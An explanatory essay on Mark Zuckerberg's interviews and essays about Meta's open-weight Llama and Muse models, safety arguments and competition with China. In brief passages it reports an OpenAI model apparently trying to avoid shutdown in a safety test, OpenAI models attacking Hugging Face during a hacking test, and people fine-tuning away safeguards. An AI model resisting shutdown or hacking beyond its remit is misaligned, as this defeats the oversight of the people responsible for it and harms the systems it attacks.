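# Mark Zuckerberg's podcast statements on open-source AI and superintelligence, 2023 to 2025

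## What were these interviews, and what was Zuckerberg's position in 2023?

Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive and controlling shareholder of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In February 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA (later written Llama), and over the next two years it published successors that people could download and run themselves. OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models on their own computers. Zuckerberg explained Meta's policy, and his views on the dangers and pace of AI, in four long podcast interviews: one with the AI researcher Lex Fridman, two with Dwarkesh Patel, who mostly interviews scientists and technology executives, and one with the comedian Joe Rogan.

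He also put his views in writing three times. In "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which the Linux news site LWN quoted at length, he argued that open AI would be safer than the alternatives. A year later, in the letter "Personal Superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his August 2026 essay, is mostly about giving individuals more powerful tools. The exact dates below come from The Zuckerberg Files' *Zuckerberg Videos* and its companion records at Marquette University.

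| Date | Interview or text | Where Llama stood |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Fridman, episode 383 | First LLaMA out since February; Llama 2 followed on 18 July |
| 18 April 2024 | Patel, first interview | Llama 3 came out the same day |
| July 2024 | "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" | Llama 3.1 came out that month |
| January 2025 | Rogan, episode 2255 | Llama 4 in training |
| 29 April 2025 | Patel, second interview | Llama 4 out since 5 April |
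| July 2025 | "Personal Superintelligence" | Llama 4 still the newest generation |
| August 2026 | "The Future is for Everyone" | No new Llama generation since 2025; Meta introduced Muse, a personal AI agent, in September |

The Dwarkesh Podcast publishes human-edited transcripts, but the available transcripts of Fridman's interview and *The Joe Rogan Experience* #2255 are machine-generated, so anyone quoting those two should check the recordings first. The Zuckerberg Files may hold better versions, but researchers have to apply for access.

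### Weights, and the quarrel over "open source"

A language model is a large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The largest of the first LLaMA models had 65 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer knowing, and can alter it.

The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights and handles customers' requests through its own service. It can therefore refuse a request, cut off a user, or correct a fault for everybody at once. A company that publishes open weights gives up this control over the copies people have downloaded.

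People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further to change how it behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on legal work. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone with the weights can use fine-tuning to undo that training.

Zuckerberg calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of that term, objects. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it pointed out that an open-source licence may not discriminate between users or fields of use, whereas Llama 2's licence restricted some commercial users and prohibited certain purposes. Meta also did not release the training data. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, replied that only a handful of weak models would satisfy a strict definition, and that nobody owns the term.

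Clegg may be right about ownership, but the label matters because Zuckerberg bases his case for safety on the record of open-source software, where outsiders can read the code. They cannot read a file of 65 billion numbers in that way, so "open weights" is a more exact name than "open source."

### From a restricted release to Llama 2

Meta began cautiously after a bad experience with Galactica, a chatbot for scientific questions that its research lab, FAIR, released in November 2022. Scientists soon found that it cited nonexistent papers on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut it down after three days of criticism, as Goldman recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024), a magazine article based on interviews with Meta's executives.

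LLaMA followed on 24 February 2023. Meta released it in four sizes under a licence that excluded commercial use (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case who would get them. Meta said the release was meant to let people without huge computing budgets study how such models work and where they fail.

The restriction lasted about a week. A member of the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download the model, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers. Meanwhile, it sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies. One request accused a user of the code-hosting site GitHub of infringing Meta's copyright.

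On 6 June two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They conceded that open access lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities and can stop a few corporations from dominating the field. But they said Meta should have foreseen the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone's son begs for money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA wrote it.

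That example is fairly weak, since a fraudster can write such a note by hand. It is harder to answer the senators' other point, that the developer of a closed model can adapt once abuse comes to light, while LLaMA would stay available to bad actors permanently. They also asked whether Meta had any policy for deciding when a model was too capable to make public. Zuckerberg reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science to VentureBeat but declined to comment further.

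The leak had strengthened the case for openness inside Meta. Developers and companies wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives asking for more, and the executives debated it in weekly calls. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, wanted a wide release because they expected outsiders to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Other executives asked how Meta would charge for something it had given away, and what the legal consequences would be if somebody used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg consulted people on every side. LeCun told Goldman that Zuckerberg then made the decision himself, saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

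Meta released Llama 2 and its weights on 18 July 2023, free for research and most commercial use. In the announcement, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for the first Llama model and said that its staff and outside contractors had tested Llama 2's safety by trying to provoke bad answers.

Tech Brew's *Meta is taking a different approach to the AI race* (2023) says Meta arrived at this position "more or less by happenstance". That seems half right. Meta did try to pull back the first LLaMA model after it leaked. But LeCun joined in 2013 after being assured that the company already open-sourced its software, and Meta had released Galactica openly before it restricted access to LLaMA. The leak and the demand that came with it probably hurried Meta towards something its researchers already wanted.

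### What Zuckerberg told Fridman

Fridman's interview came after the leak and some weeks before Llama 2. Much of it concerns jiu-jitsu, headsets and layoffs. The page for Lex Fridman Podcast *#383* lists AI policy chapters on open source (from 23:01), the next model (35:32), existential risk (2:16:00), power (2:22:23) and the timeline for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (2:25:55).

When asked how Meta had decided to release LLaMA, Zuckerberg first said that letting researchers share their work helps a company hire the best ones, because they want to share it. He also thought it would be good if more than "a small number of big companies" could build leading AI, given that training such a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta also stood to gain from outsiders' work. Volunteers had written llama.cpp, a program that runs the model efficiently enough for a laptop, and Meta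 could now run its own copies with much less computing power. He compared this with the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server designs in the hope that wider use would make them cheaper and better.

Zuckerberg was relaxed about the leak. He said Meta had shared the model with so many researchers that "it did leave the building", but that no reputable company was putting it into products without a licence. His answer addressed commercial rights, whereas the senators were worried about fraudsters, who would ignore a licence.

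Zuckerberg argued that scrutiny makes software safer because when many people examine a program, they find its security holes. He considered this more reliable than keeping the code secret. He thought openness would also be more likely to lead to good alignment for AI at its scale at the time, meaning models that reliably do what people intend.

The analogy with open software holds only in part. Outsiders with the weights can run experiments that a closed service does not allow, and Zuckerberg said Meta was learning from the fine-tuning recipes that universities and others had tried on LLaMA. But finding flaws makes open software safer only if users install the corrected version, which they do because they want to be protected. Someone who has downloaded a model to write scams has no reason to swap it for a safer one. The most concrete benefit Zuckerberg described, llama.cpp, was a saving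 in cost, and he named no dangerous fault that outsiders had found in LLaMA and Meta had then fixed.

In the interview, Zuckerberg relied more on the claim that there was not yet much to fear from AI. He described current models as "very basic tools", powerful only in the way that databases and web servers are, and said nobody looking at LLaMA would mistake it for superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He added that LLaMA was not even at the frontier, since he understood the largest models from OpenAI and Google to be about ten times its size. This second point no longer held in 2024, when, according to Goldman, the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks.

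Zuckerberg cautioned from the start that whether everyone should have access to the most advanced models would become "a bigger question" as models approached superhuman intelligence. Meta had not decided what it would do then, and he did not want listeners to take its current policy as a promise about every future model. He pointed out that Meta already kept some software private, including the core code of WhatsApp and Instagram, though he said this was because few others would find it useful.

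Zuckerberg was guarded about the next model. When Fridman asked whether Meta would open-source it, he replied that the question was "how to do it", which suggests that the company was no longer debating whether to. He said most of the current work went into making the model safe enough to serve as infrastructure for Meta's products and other people's. He liked LeCun's idea that a broad community might fine-tune models together, as volunteers write Wikipedia, but he had not worked out how to run such a project. He saw his competitors as building one assistant for everybody, whereas he expected people to use many different AIs, with creators and small businesses each having their own, a view that fit with releasing open weights.

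Fridman then brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. Zuckerberg said that when serious people raise a concern that grave about your work, you have to think about it. He concluded "for now" that the systems were far from the kind Yudkowsky feared, and that too much attention to unlikely catastrophes could distract companies from fraud and scams, which were certain to come. Fortune (2023) reported that Clegg made a similar argument the following month, telling the BBC that many warnings about existential risk concerned models that did not yet exist.

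Zuckerberg went further than Clegg by separating intelligence from autonomy. In the human brain, he said, the neocortex does the thinking, but it serves older and simpler structures that supply the impulses. An AI might likewise become far more intelligent than a person and remain a tool. A virus has no intelligence, yet it does great harm because it spreads by itself. He concluded that policymakers should concentrate on autonomy, and that people needed to learn how to govern it before building systems that make many decisions on their own.

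This position would permit very capable models as long as they stayed tools, but it is hard to reconcile with open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to other software, give it a goal and let it run, so the developer no longer controls how much autonomy it gets. The position is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's own plans, since he had told Fridman earlier that every creator would have an AI agent able to act on their behalf. He did not address either problem.

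When Fridman asked whether building superintelligence might make him the most powerful man in the world, and corrupt him, Zuckerberg again argued for openness. He did not think the world would be well served by a few organisations having such a technology to themselves, and he said that lopsided advances had produced strange situations in the past. He leaned further towards openness than he had earlier in the conversation, saying there was "a good chance" that open-sourcing would remain right even close to superintelligence. He was quite confident that it was net positive in 2023, but said he had certainly not decided about the later stage and that people would have time to debate it.

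Whether they would have time depended on how fast AI advanced, and he would not name a year. At one extreme, he said, one or two more breakthroughs like the recent one might bring something close to general intelligence. At the other, excitement would give way to disappointment, as had happened more often in the history of technology, and the next big advance would take five, ten or fifteen years. He guessed that breakthroughs would not arrive every six months, and said he was usually an optimist about such things, so progress might be even slower. Earlier he had said he doubted that making language models bigger would be enough.

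Another reason he gave to expect gradual progress was that if AI systems learn largely from people's feedback, much of their development has to happen "in human time", however fast the machines are. He also said the world already lived with things more intelligent than any individual, such as companies and the stock market, and had benefited from them as long as they kept one another in balance.

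## Why did he want to release Llama's weights, and when would he stop?

In April 2024, on the day Llama 3 came out, Patel asked Zuckerberg on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether he would still publish the weights of a model that Meta had spent $10 billion to train, if tests showed it was totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He then explained (from 1:04:53) how giving away such an expensive model could help Meta.

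### The business case

His precedent was the Open Compute Project, which he had also mentioned to Fridman. Other companies adopted Meta's designs, so suppliers built their production around them. Volumes rose, prices fell, and by his account Meta saved billions of dollars.

He hoped outsiders would find cheaper ways to run the Llama models. He expected Meta to spend "tens, or a hundred billion dollars or more" on AI over time. A 10% saving on $100 billion would be $10 billion, enough to pay for Patel's hypothetical model, but the same saving on $20 billion would be only $2 billion.

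The calculation holds only if openness causes the whole saving. Meta's own engineers also work on efficiency and would find some of that 10% without outside help. If outsiders accounted for a quarter of it, publishing the weights would save Meta $2.5 billion on the same $100 billion.

But the benefits of releasing the weights also don't have to reach $10 billion, because Meta wanted a model for its own products and would have paid for the training anyway. They only have to exceed what Meta gives up by releasing them, which is the money it could have charged for access and any lead over rivals who use the weights. Zuckerberg thought the lost lead would matter little if competitors had comparable models, because Meta would not be giving away "some kind of crazy advantage". So Meta would lose more by releasing weights if it ever took the lead.

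He also wanted to escape gatekeepers. Apple and Google decide what apps may do on phones, and they take a share of apps' revenue. He was more upset that Apple had blocked features Meta wanted to launch. He feared that a few companies with closed models would get the same power over everyone who builds on AI.

That is a good reason for Meta to train its own model but a weaker one for publishing it, since Meta would be just as independent of OpenAI and Google if it kept the weights private. Zuckerberg connected the two by arguing that other developers also dislike gatekeepers, so they would build on Llama and Meta would get some of their improvements back.

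All of this assumed that the model was not the product Meta sold. He said Meta publishes low-level infrastructure but not the code for Instagram. If Llama turned out to be like a database, Meta could share it and still compete through the apps it built on top. If the model became "more of the product itself", releasing it would be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think that had happened yet.

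Meta did want some money from Llama. The licence required the largest companies to make a deal with Meta before using the model, and Zuckerberg said he wanted a share of the revenue when cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon resold it. He did not know how much this would bring in, and said it was not the main purpose of the release.

### What would make him stop

Earlier in the same interview (37:21), he had said he was "very pro open source" but had not committed to releasing everything. Meta would decide case by case, and would withhold a model's weights if the model showed some "qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

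Patel asked for an example. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, since any product can behave badly and Meta had already worked to stop Llama 2 from helping people commit violence. He cared less about which bad behaviour appeared than about whether Meta could mitigate it. Patel later said he wished Meta would write down in advance what would stop a release, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called that "a fair point" on existential risk but offered no threshold.

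In 2024 Zuckerberg put a safety condition and a commercial condition on releasing Llama's weights. Only Meta could judge whether either had been met, so an outsider could not have used them to predict what Meta would do with Llama 5.

His essay that July was much more confident. He compared AI to operating systems. In earlier decades, large technology companies each sold a closed version of Unix. Linux, which anyone could modify, began as the cheaper option but eventually overtook them, and it now runs most cloud computing. He expected AI to develop the same way. He wrote that Llama 3 was already competitive with the best models, and he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. He also repeated that releasing models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to them was not its business.

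The Linux comparison leaves out how each project is developed. Thousands of people at many companies write Linux, and if one company leaves, the others continue the work. Outsiders can fine-tune Llama, but only Meta trained each new generation, at a cost of billions. After Meta moved on to another family of models, no community produced a Llama 5.

### Llama 4 and the licence

By the second interview with Patel, in April 2025, the forecast looked doubtful. Patel pointed out that Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models then available, ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It also seemed to trail small models from OpenAI and Google on several major benchmarks.

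Zuckerberg replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that such tests often measure things ordinary users don't do, and that many are easy to game. He said his team had found it fairly easy to tune a version of Maverick that could get "way at the top" of the Arena, but that the released version was not tuned this way. He didn't mention that Meta had entered a specially tuned version in the Arena at launch and publicised its score.

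He preferred to judge a model by how much people valued it inside Meta AI, the company's assistant. When Patel objected that nobody could compare other models that way, Zuckerberg said Meta might be able to test some of them in the assistant. He also argued that most consumers would rather have a good answer in half a second than wait half a minute for a better one.

This is a reasonable defence of Llama 4 as a component of Meta's apps, but it doesn't support the forecast, which was about having the most advanced models. Meta had announced but not released Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with more than 2 trillion weights, which Zuckerberg himself described as the company's first model "sort of at the frontier".

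Patel also asked about the licence. A company with more than 700 million users needed Meta's permission to use Llama. Developers had to display "built with Llama", and any model they trained with it needed a name beginning with "Llama". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its models under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions.

Zuckerberg did not consider the licence terms onerous. He said Meta was spending billions, so it could fairly ask Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Apple to talk to Meta first. The complaints he had heard came from "open-source purists", not from companies that wanted to use the model. He said Meta would reconsider the terms if good alternatives appeared and the licence began to put people off.

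The rule was a clumsy way to get a share of resale revenue. It applied to a company like Apple that might only want Llama for its own products, but not to smaller firms whose whole business was renting out access to models.

When Patel asked whether Meta could use other people's open models, now that there were several good ones, Zuckerberg said Meta needed models of particular sizes and speeds. He was also "a little more worried" about whether the others would keep publishing theirs. He thought some had opened up only because Meta had pushed the industry that way, and that they might close again if Meta stopped. He gave Android as an example of an open system that had become steadily more closed.

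### A sixteen-month pause

Meta then stopped publishing general-purpose language models for a while. In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg called for greater caution because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta did not release Behemoth or either of the models he had promised Patel, the small "Little Llama" and a reasoning model. Its next general-purpose model appeared in April 2026, and *Life After Llama*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, calls it the company's first in a year.

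Muse Spark was the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a group formed in mid-2025, and Meta did not release its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as a clean break from Llama, which had middling results with users and in independent rankings. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open models.

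| Date | Model | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open weights, Llama licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's own services |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta's own services at first |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Meta's paid services |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, Muse Model License |

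Meta resumed open releases with Muse Glimmer, which came out on the same day as Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay. Nolan, in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), describes it as designed to run on a laptop. It has 30 billion weights, and Meta made it by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), called this licence a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

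Meta also promised to publish the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model, though Meta gave the open version extra safety training.

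Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers. The announcement also reports that new software made individual calculations on the chips up to 3.95 times as fast, but sped up the whole system by only 3% on one AMD chip. Saving 10% across Meta's entire budget is possible, but it would take many such improvements.

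The new licence fits Zuckerberg's stated aim better than the 700-million rule did. Riley (2026) explains in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software without a fee. A company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. This condition targets resellers directly and reaches far smaller ones than the 700-million rule did. The licence also bans military and critical infrastructure uses, so, like Llama's, it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

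Three days earlier, Meta had introduced two better models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta calls them its most capable models and offers them to paying developers and subscribers of its coding product (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). It had also built Muse Spark 1.3 between Muse Spark 1.2 and these models. Meta was therefore giving away a model two steps behind its best, which limits what rivals can gain from it.

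The sixteen months were also a rough test of Zuckerberg's worry that other companies would stop releasing open models, but they continued during Meta's pause. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released an open model called Inkling in July 2026, Nvidia had one called Nemotron 3 Ultra, and several Chinese companies kept releasing theirs. Zuckerberg wrote in August that the open ecosystem was strong.

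He had a stronger case about American models. In Meta's own comparison, which Riley reports, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, while Inkling scored 31.1 and Nemotron 27.2. The Chinese models were much closer competitors. Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test where Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, though Meta's model beat all the listed rivals at choosing and using software tools.

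### Whose models became the standard?

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that good open AI should become the standard, and in 2025 he wanted that standard to be American. He believed models carry the values of the people who make them. French users of an early Llama had complained that it sounded like an American who had learned French. He also worried that code written by a foreign model might contain deliberate weaknesses that the government of the model's home country could exploit later. He thought people would generally prefer Llama 4 to DeepSeek's models.

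Many American companies have since chosen Chinese open models. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, published their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The report found that these models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance the market wanted.

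The chairmen's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Keeping the models on American servers makes user data much less likely to go to China, but it would not remove the values or planted weaknesses that Zuckerberg had in mind, because those would be in the weights.

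The chairmen want Washington to support American developers, and they present the trend as a repeat of Huawei's spread through American phone networks. But the figures came from the companies themselves, and they are enough to show that Llama did not become the default even for large American firms. Three companies are too few to establish Chinese models' market share, and the chairmen concede that much of the use is hard to track. Muse Spark Open had been out for only five weeks, so it is too early to say whether it will win back any of those large firms.

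In 2025, Patel doubted that there would be a standard, since a developer could easily switch from DeepSeek to Llama. DoorDash's experience mostly supports him. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, which suggests that it wasn't locked in to one of them, but it estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything. This matters for Zuckerberg's business case too, because a company can earn nothing directly from an open model that is used on an enormous scale. Meta could afford that while advertising paid for everything, but it is less attractive to a company that has started selling its models.

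In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg partly blamed China's lead in open models on restrictions on American labs' training data. He opposed banning foreign models and asked the US government to make it easier for American ones to compete. Meta probably contributed to China's lead too, since it published no new general-purpose language model in the sixteen months before Muse Glimmer.

### Did he change his mind?

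Zuckerberg may have reversed himself. In 2024 he told Patel that many investors could not understand why Meta would open-source its models and assumed this was a temporary phase before the company made them proprietary. He compared them to Romans before Augustus, who could think of peace only as a gap between wars. Two years later Meta launched a proprietary model. In August 2026 he wrote that Meta would "resume" open releases, conceding that it had stopped.

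The other reading is that he stopped under conditions he had described in 2024. He never promised to release everything, and he had told both Fridman and Patel so. He had also said the calculation would change if the model became the product. That happened in 2026, when Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.1 for less than most competitors charged and Zuckerberg complained about their "very high margins", as *Meta Sparks A Price War* recounts.

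His safety condition explains less. The first Muse Spark was weak at coding and at working as an agent, according to *Life After Llama*, so it is hard to see what qualitative change would have made it too dangerous to publish. Six months later Meta published a more capable successor. By then Meta had added safety training and adopted a written framework with thresholds for release, much as Patel had suggested. Zuckerberg had also said that Meta's board would approve the criteria. Better safeguards may therefore explain some of the delay, but the reason he gave in August was that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running".

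The second reading seems closer to the truth, but it is a weak defence. Meta itself decided to start selling its models, so it could trigger the commercial condition whenever it liked. Anyone who built on Llama because of the July 2024 essay had read there that Meta was not in the business of selling models.

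## How did he answer the claim that open weights are dangerous?

In his April 2024 interview with Zuckerberg on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel's main objection to open weights was that anyone who has them can fine-tune the safeguards away. Patel thought models were still very far from being dangerous, but he asked what Meta would do about one that could explain what to change after a failed attempt to grow smallpox.

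Zuckerberg agreed that it was an issue that some people would act in bad faith and try to strip out the model's protections, though he expected most to use it as released. He offered no way to prevent this, but argued that AI concentrated in one institution could be as dangerous as widely available AI. He said he stayed up at night worrying more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as a hostile government or company.

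He is therefore comparing two dangers, and his argument depends on how well widely available AI would protect people from someone with a stronger AI system.

### The hacker from the future

Zuckerberg explained the protection with an analogy. Most software contains security holes that nobody has found yet. If a hacker could travel back a year or two with a list of the holes discovered since, he could break into almost any system, because nobody at the time would know what to fix. A very intelligent AI might find the same holes by itself and give its owner the same advantage.

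Zuckerberg said that society copes with security holes partly through open-source software, because when somebody fixes a fault, banks, hospitals and governments can all install the fix. He expected widely deployed AI to make systems more secure in the same way.

This assumes that defenders have AI about as good as the attacker's and that they install fixes quickly. A hospital that takes six months to update its computers remains vulnerable during that time, even if the fix is free.

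The analogy also shifts from open software to open models. A bank can pay for a closed model to search its code for faults, then install the fix like everyone else. Open weights matter more if the closed model's owner refuses to serve the bank or is itself untrustworthy.

Patel asked exactly how other people's open AI would stop someone from causing mayhem. Zuckerberg answered that an attacker with a weaker AI would succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. Patel then asked, what if biological weapons didn't work like that? "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg said. He thought worrying about biological weapons made sense, and suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training. He conceded that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI that could understand and balance the threat.

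When Patel asked about a model that deceived its developers, Zuckerberg talked instead about people using AI to spread misinformation. He described foreign governments' attempts to interfere in elections as an arms race in which Meta blocks one technique and they return with another, but he thought Meta's systems were improving faster. Meta's experience is good evidence that a defender with strong AI can win. But Meta runs the network it is defending and can change its filters at any time, so its experience is weak evidence about what happens when the defenders are millions of separate organisations.

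### More computing power, and theft by China

Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay divided harms into unintentional ones, where an AI does damage that nobody running it wanted, and intentional ones, where somebody uses it to do damage. If everyone downloads the same model, the defender's AI is no longer stronger than the attacker's. On intentional harm, Zuckerberg argued that governments and large institutions could still use similar models to keep bad actors in check because they would have more computing power.

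More computing power helps with tasks like scanning code or filtering messages, because running more copies of a model gets more done. It helps less when the target is a small clinic whose computers no government is monitoring. The newsletter Transformer criticised the essay for citing Meta's goal of mitigating risks before release without acknowledging that people can trivially undo the mitigations. Zuckerberg had accepted this point when Patel raised it three months earlier.

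He again relied on outside scrutiny to address unintentional harm. He had told Patel that Meta wanted to see what outsiders observed before deciding whether to release a model. But outsiders can study the weights only after a release, so their findings can at best inform the decision about the next model. This approach works if dangers appear gradually from one generation to the next.

Zuckerberg also claimed in the essay that closing American models would not keep them from China, which would steal them. He repeated this on The Joe Rogan Experience in January 2025, saying that if developers tried to lock AI down, the only people with access would be the big companies and "the Chinese government that steals it from them".

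He may well be right that companies would struggle to protect their weights from a determined government. But theft takes effort and can fail, and a government that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself. Publishing the weights guarantees that the government can get them, and so can any criminal who wants them. Meta's safety rules require it to protect the weights of its most dangerous models from theft, which would make little sense if theft were inevitable.

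China can also learn from closed models without taking the weights. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation. This supports Zuckerberg's view that closed models leak. However, he also wrote in August 2026 that export controls on chips had succeeded in slowing foreign laboratories, so he doesn't think denying China technology is always futile. Since Chinese developers now publish some of the strongest open models, keeping Meta's open models from them would achieve less than it might have in 2024.

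### God, guns and intelligence without a will

Rogan hoped that the right people would be in control of AI "when it becomes God". Zuckerberg replied (from about 2:05:30) that it would be God only if one company or government controlled it. He argued that someone with the world's only computer and internet connection would seem to have inhuman powers, but now that billions of people have them, they make everyone more capable without making anyone a god.

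He also compared AI to guns, which people own partly to defend one another, and said nobody would want to live in a world where one person had all of them. He particularly disliked the idea of a foreign government having the only powerful AI.

Guns protect people mainly by making attackers afraid of being shot. This works only if defenders know who is attacking them and the attacker cares about surviving. Both conditions may fail with an anonymous hacker or someone who releases a virus. Zuckerberg's computer security analogy is better because defenders can fix a vulnerability without knowing who might exploit it.

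Rogan was more worried that AI would become sentient and act on its own. Zuckerberg said people tend to confuse intelligence, will and consciousness, but today's assistants have shown that these can exist separately. He said Meta AI uses a lot of intelligence to answer a question, then stops without going on to want anything. He had similarly told Patel that intelligence could be "pretty separated" from consciousness and agency.

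Rogan brought up a safety test in which an OpenAI model reportedly tried to avoid being shut down. Zuckerberg, who had not heard of it, said the result would depend on the goal the model had been given. When Rogan read out that the testers had told it to achieve its objectives "at all costs", Zuckerberg said developers had to be careful about guardrails. He thought this mattered especially for reasoning models, which explore many possible responses before choosing one. He added that such models would need a lot of computing power for some time, which might limit who could run them.

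This is a fair reply to the fear that an intelligent system will have desires of its own. It is less reassuring about open weights, because Meta cannot set the goal or the guardrails for a copy on someone else's computer. A model can also do harm while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, even if it has no consciousness or will of its own.

### Software: a race the defenders can win

In August 2026 Zuckerberg predicted that AI would eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for the same security holes, and defenders have to find and fix them first.

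Zuckerberg's example of open models helping defenders was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had targeted the company during a test of their hacking abilities, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Zuckerberg wrote that Hugging Face had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities. It could run them on its own machines without asking permission. This is valuable in an emergency because a closed service may refuse to help analyse an attack if the request looks too much like an attempt to carry one out.

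Zuckerberg's case is therefore reasonable for software, though the advantage goes to organisations that can patch quickly. He seems to recognise this in his August essay for Meta, where he proposed that leading laboratories give the US government access to models still in training, along with engineers who could help secure critical systems before release. That would give defenders a head start, which they would not get if Meta published the weights for everyone on the same day.

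### Biology: where a patch takes much longer

A software developer can send a fix around the world in hours, but scientists facing a new disease have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade people to take it. Good AI might speed up the laboratory work, but someone using the same AI to cause an outbreak has to succeed only once.

The best evidence against immediate alarm is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of them. The novices may have lacked practical skills that a chatbot could not supply.

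However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. It also tested novices, while Meta's safety rules separately cover skilled groups, who might need help with only one or two difficult steps. The result is evidence against the claim that 2025 models made amateurs dangerous, but it can't show that the stronger models of late 2026 are safe to publish.

Zuckerberg suggested to Patel that developers leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. This suits open weights better than teaching the model to refuse, because fine-tuning can recover knowledge the model was trained to withhold, while someone would have to find and add knowledge it never had. Leaving the knowledge out would be harder for a model meant to help design drugs, since much of the same biology is useful both for designing drugs and for causing harm.

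By August 2026 he had partly moved away from the software analogy. He called for "additional humility" about biological risk because history offers few precedents. He wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because it was less profitable than hacking. He wanted governments to restrict the physical materials, which he thought would be easier to control than knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster.

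Controlling materials is a sensible policy whether or not models are open. But Zuckerberg also wrote that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That approach suits open weights poorly because Meta could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded. The first clear example might be an attack, so it would be safer to decide before release.

### From "a fair point" to written limits

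In 2024, Patel asked for written limits (1:10:55). Zuckerberg, who already reserved the right to withhold a model, said Meta was focusing on harms such as fraud and violence, which he expected to matter more for the next generation or two of models. Patel replied that a company of Meta's size could handle both.

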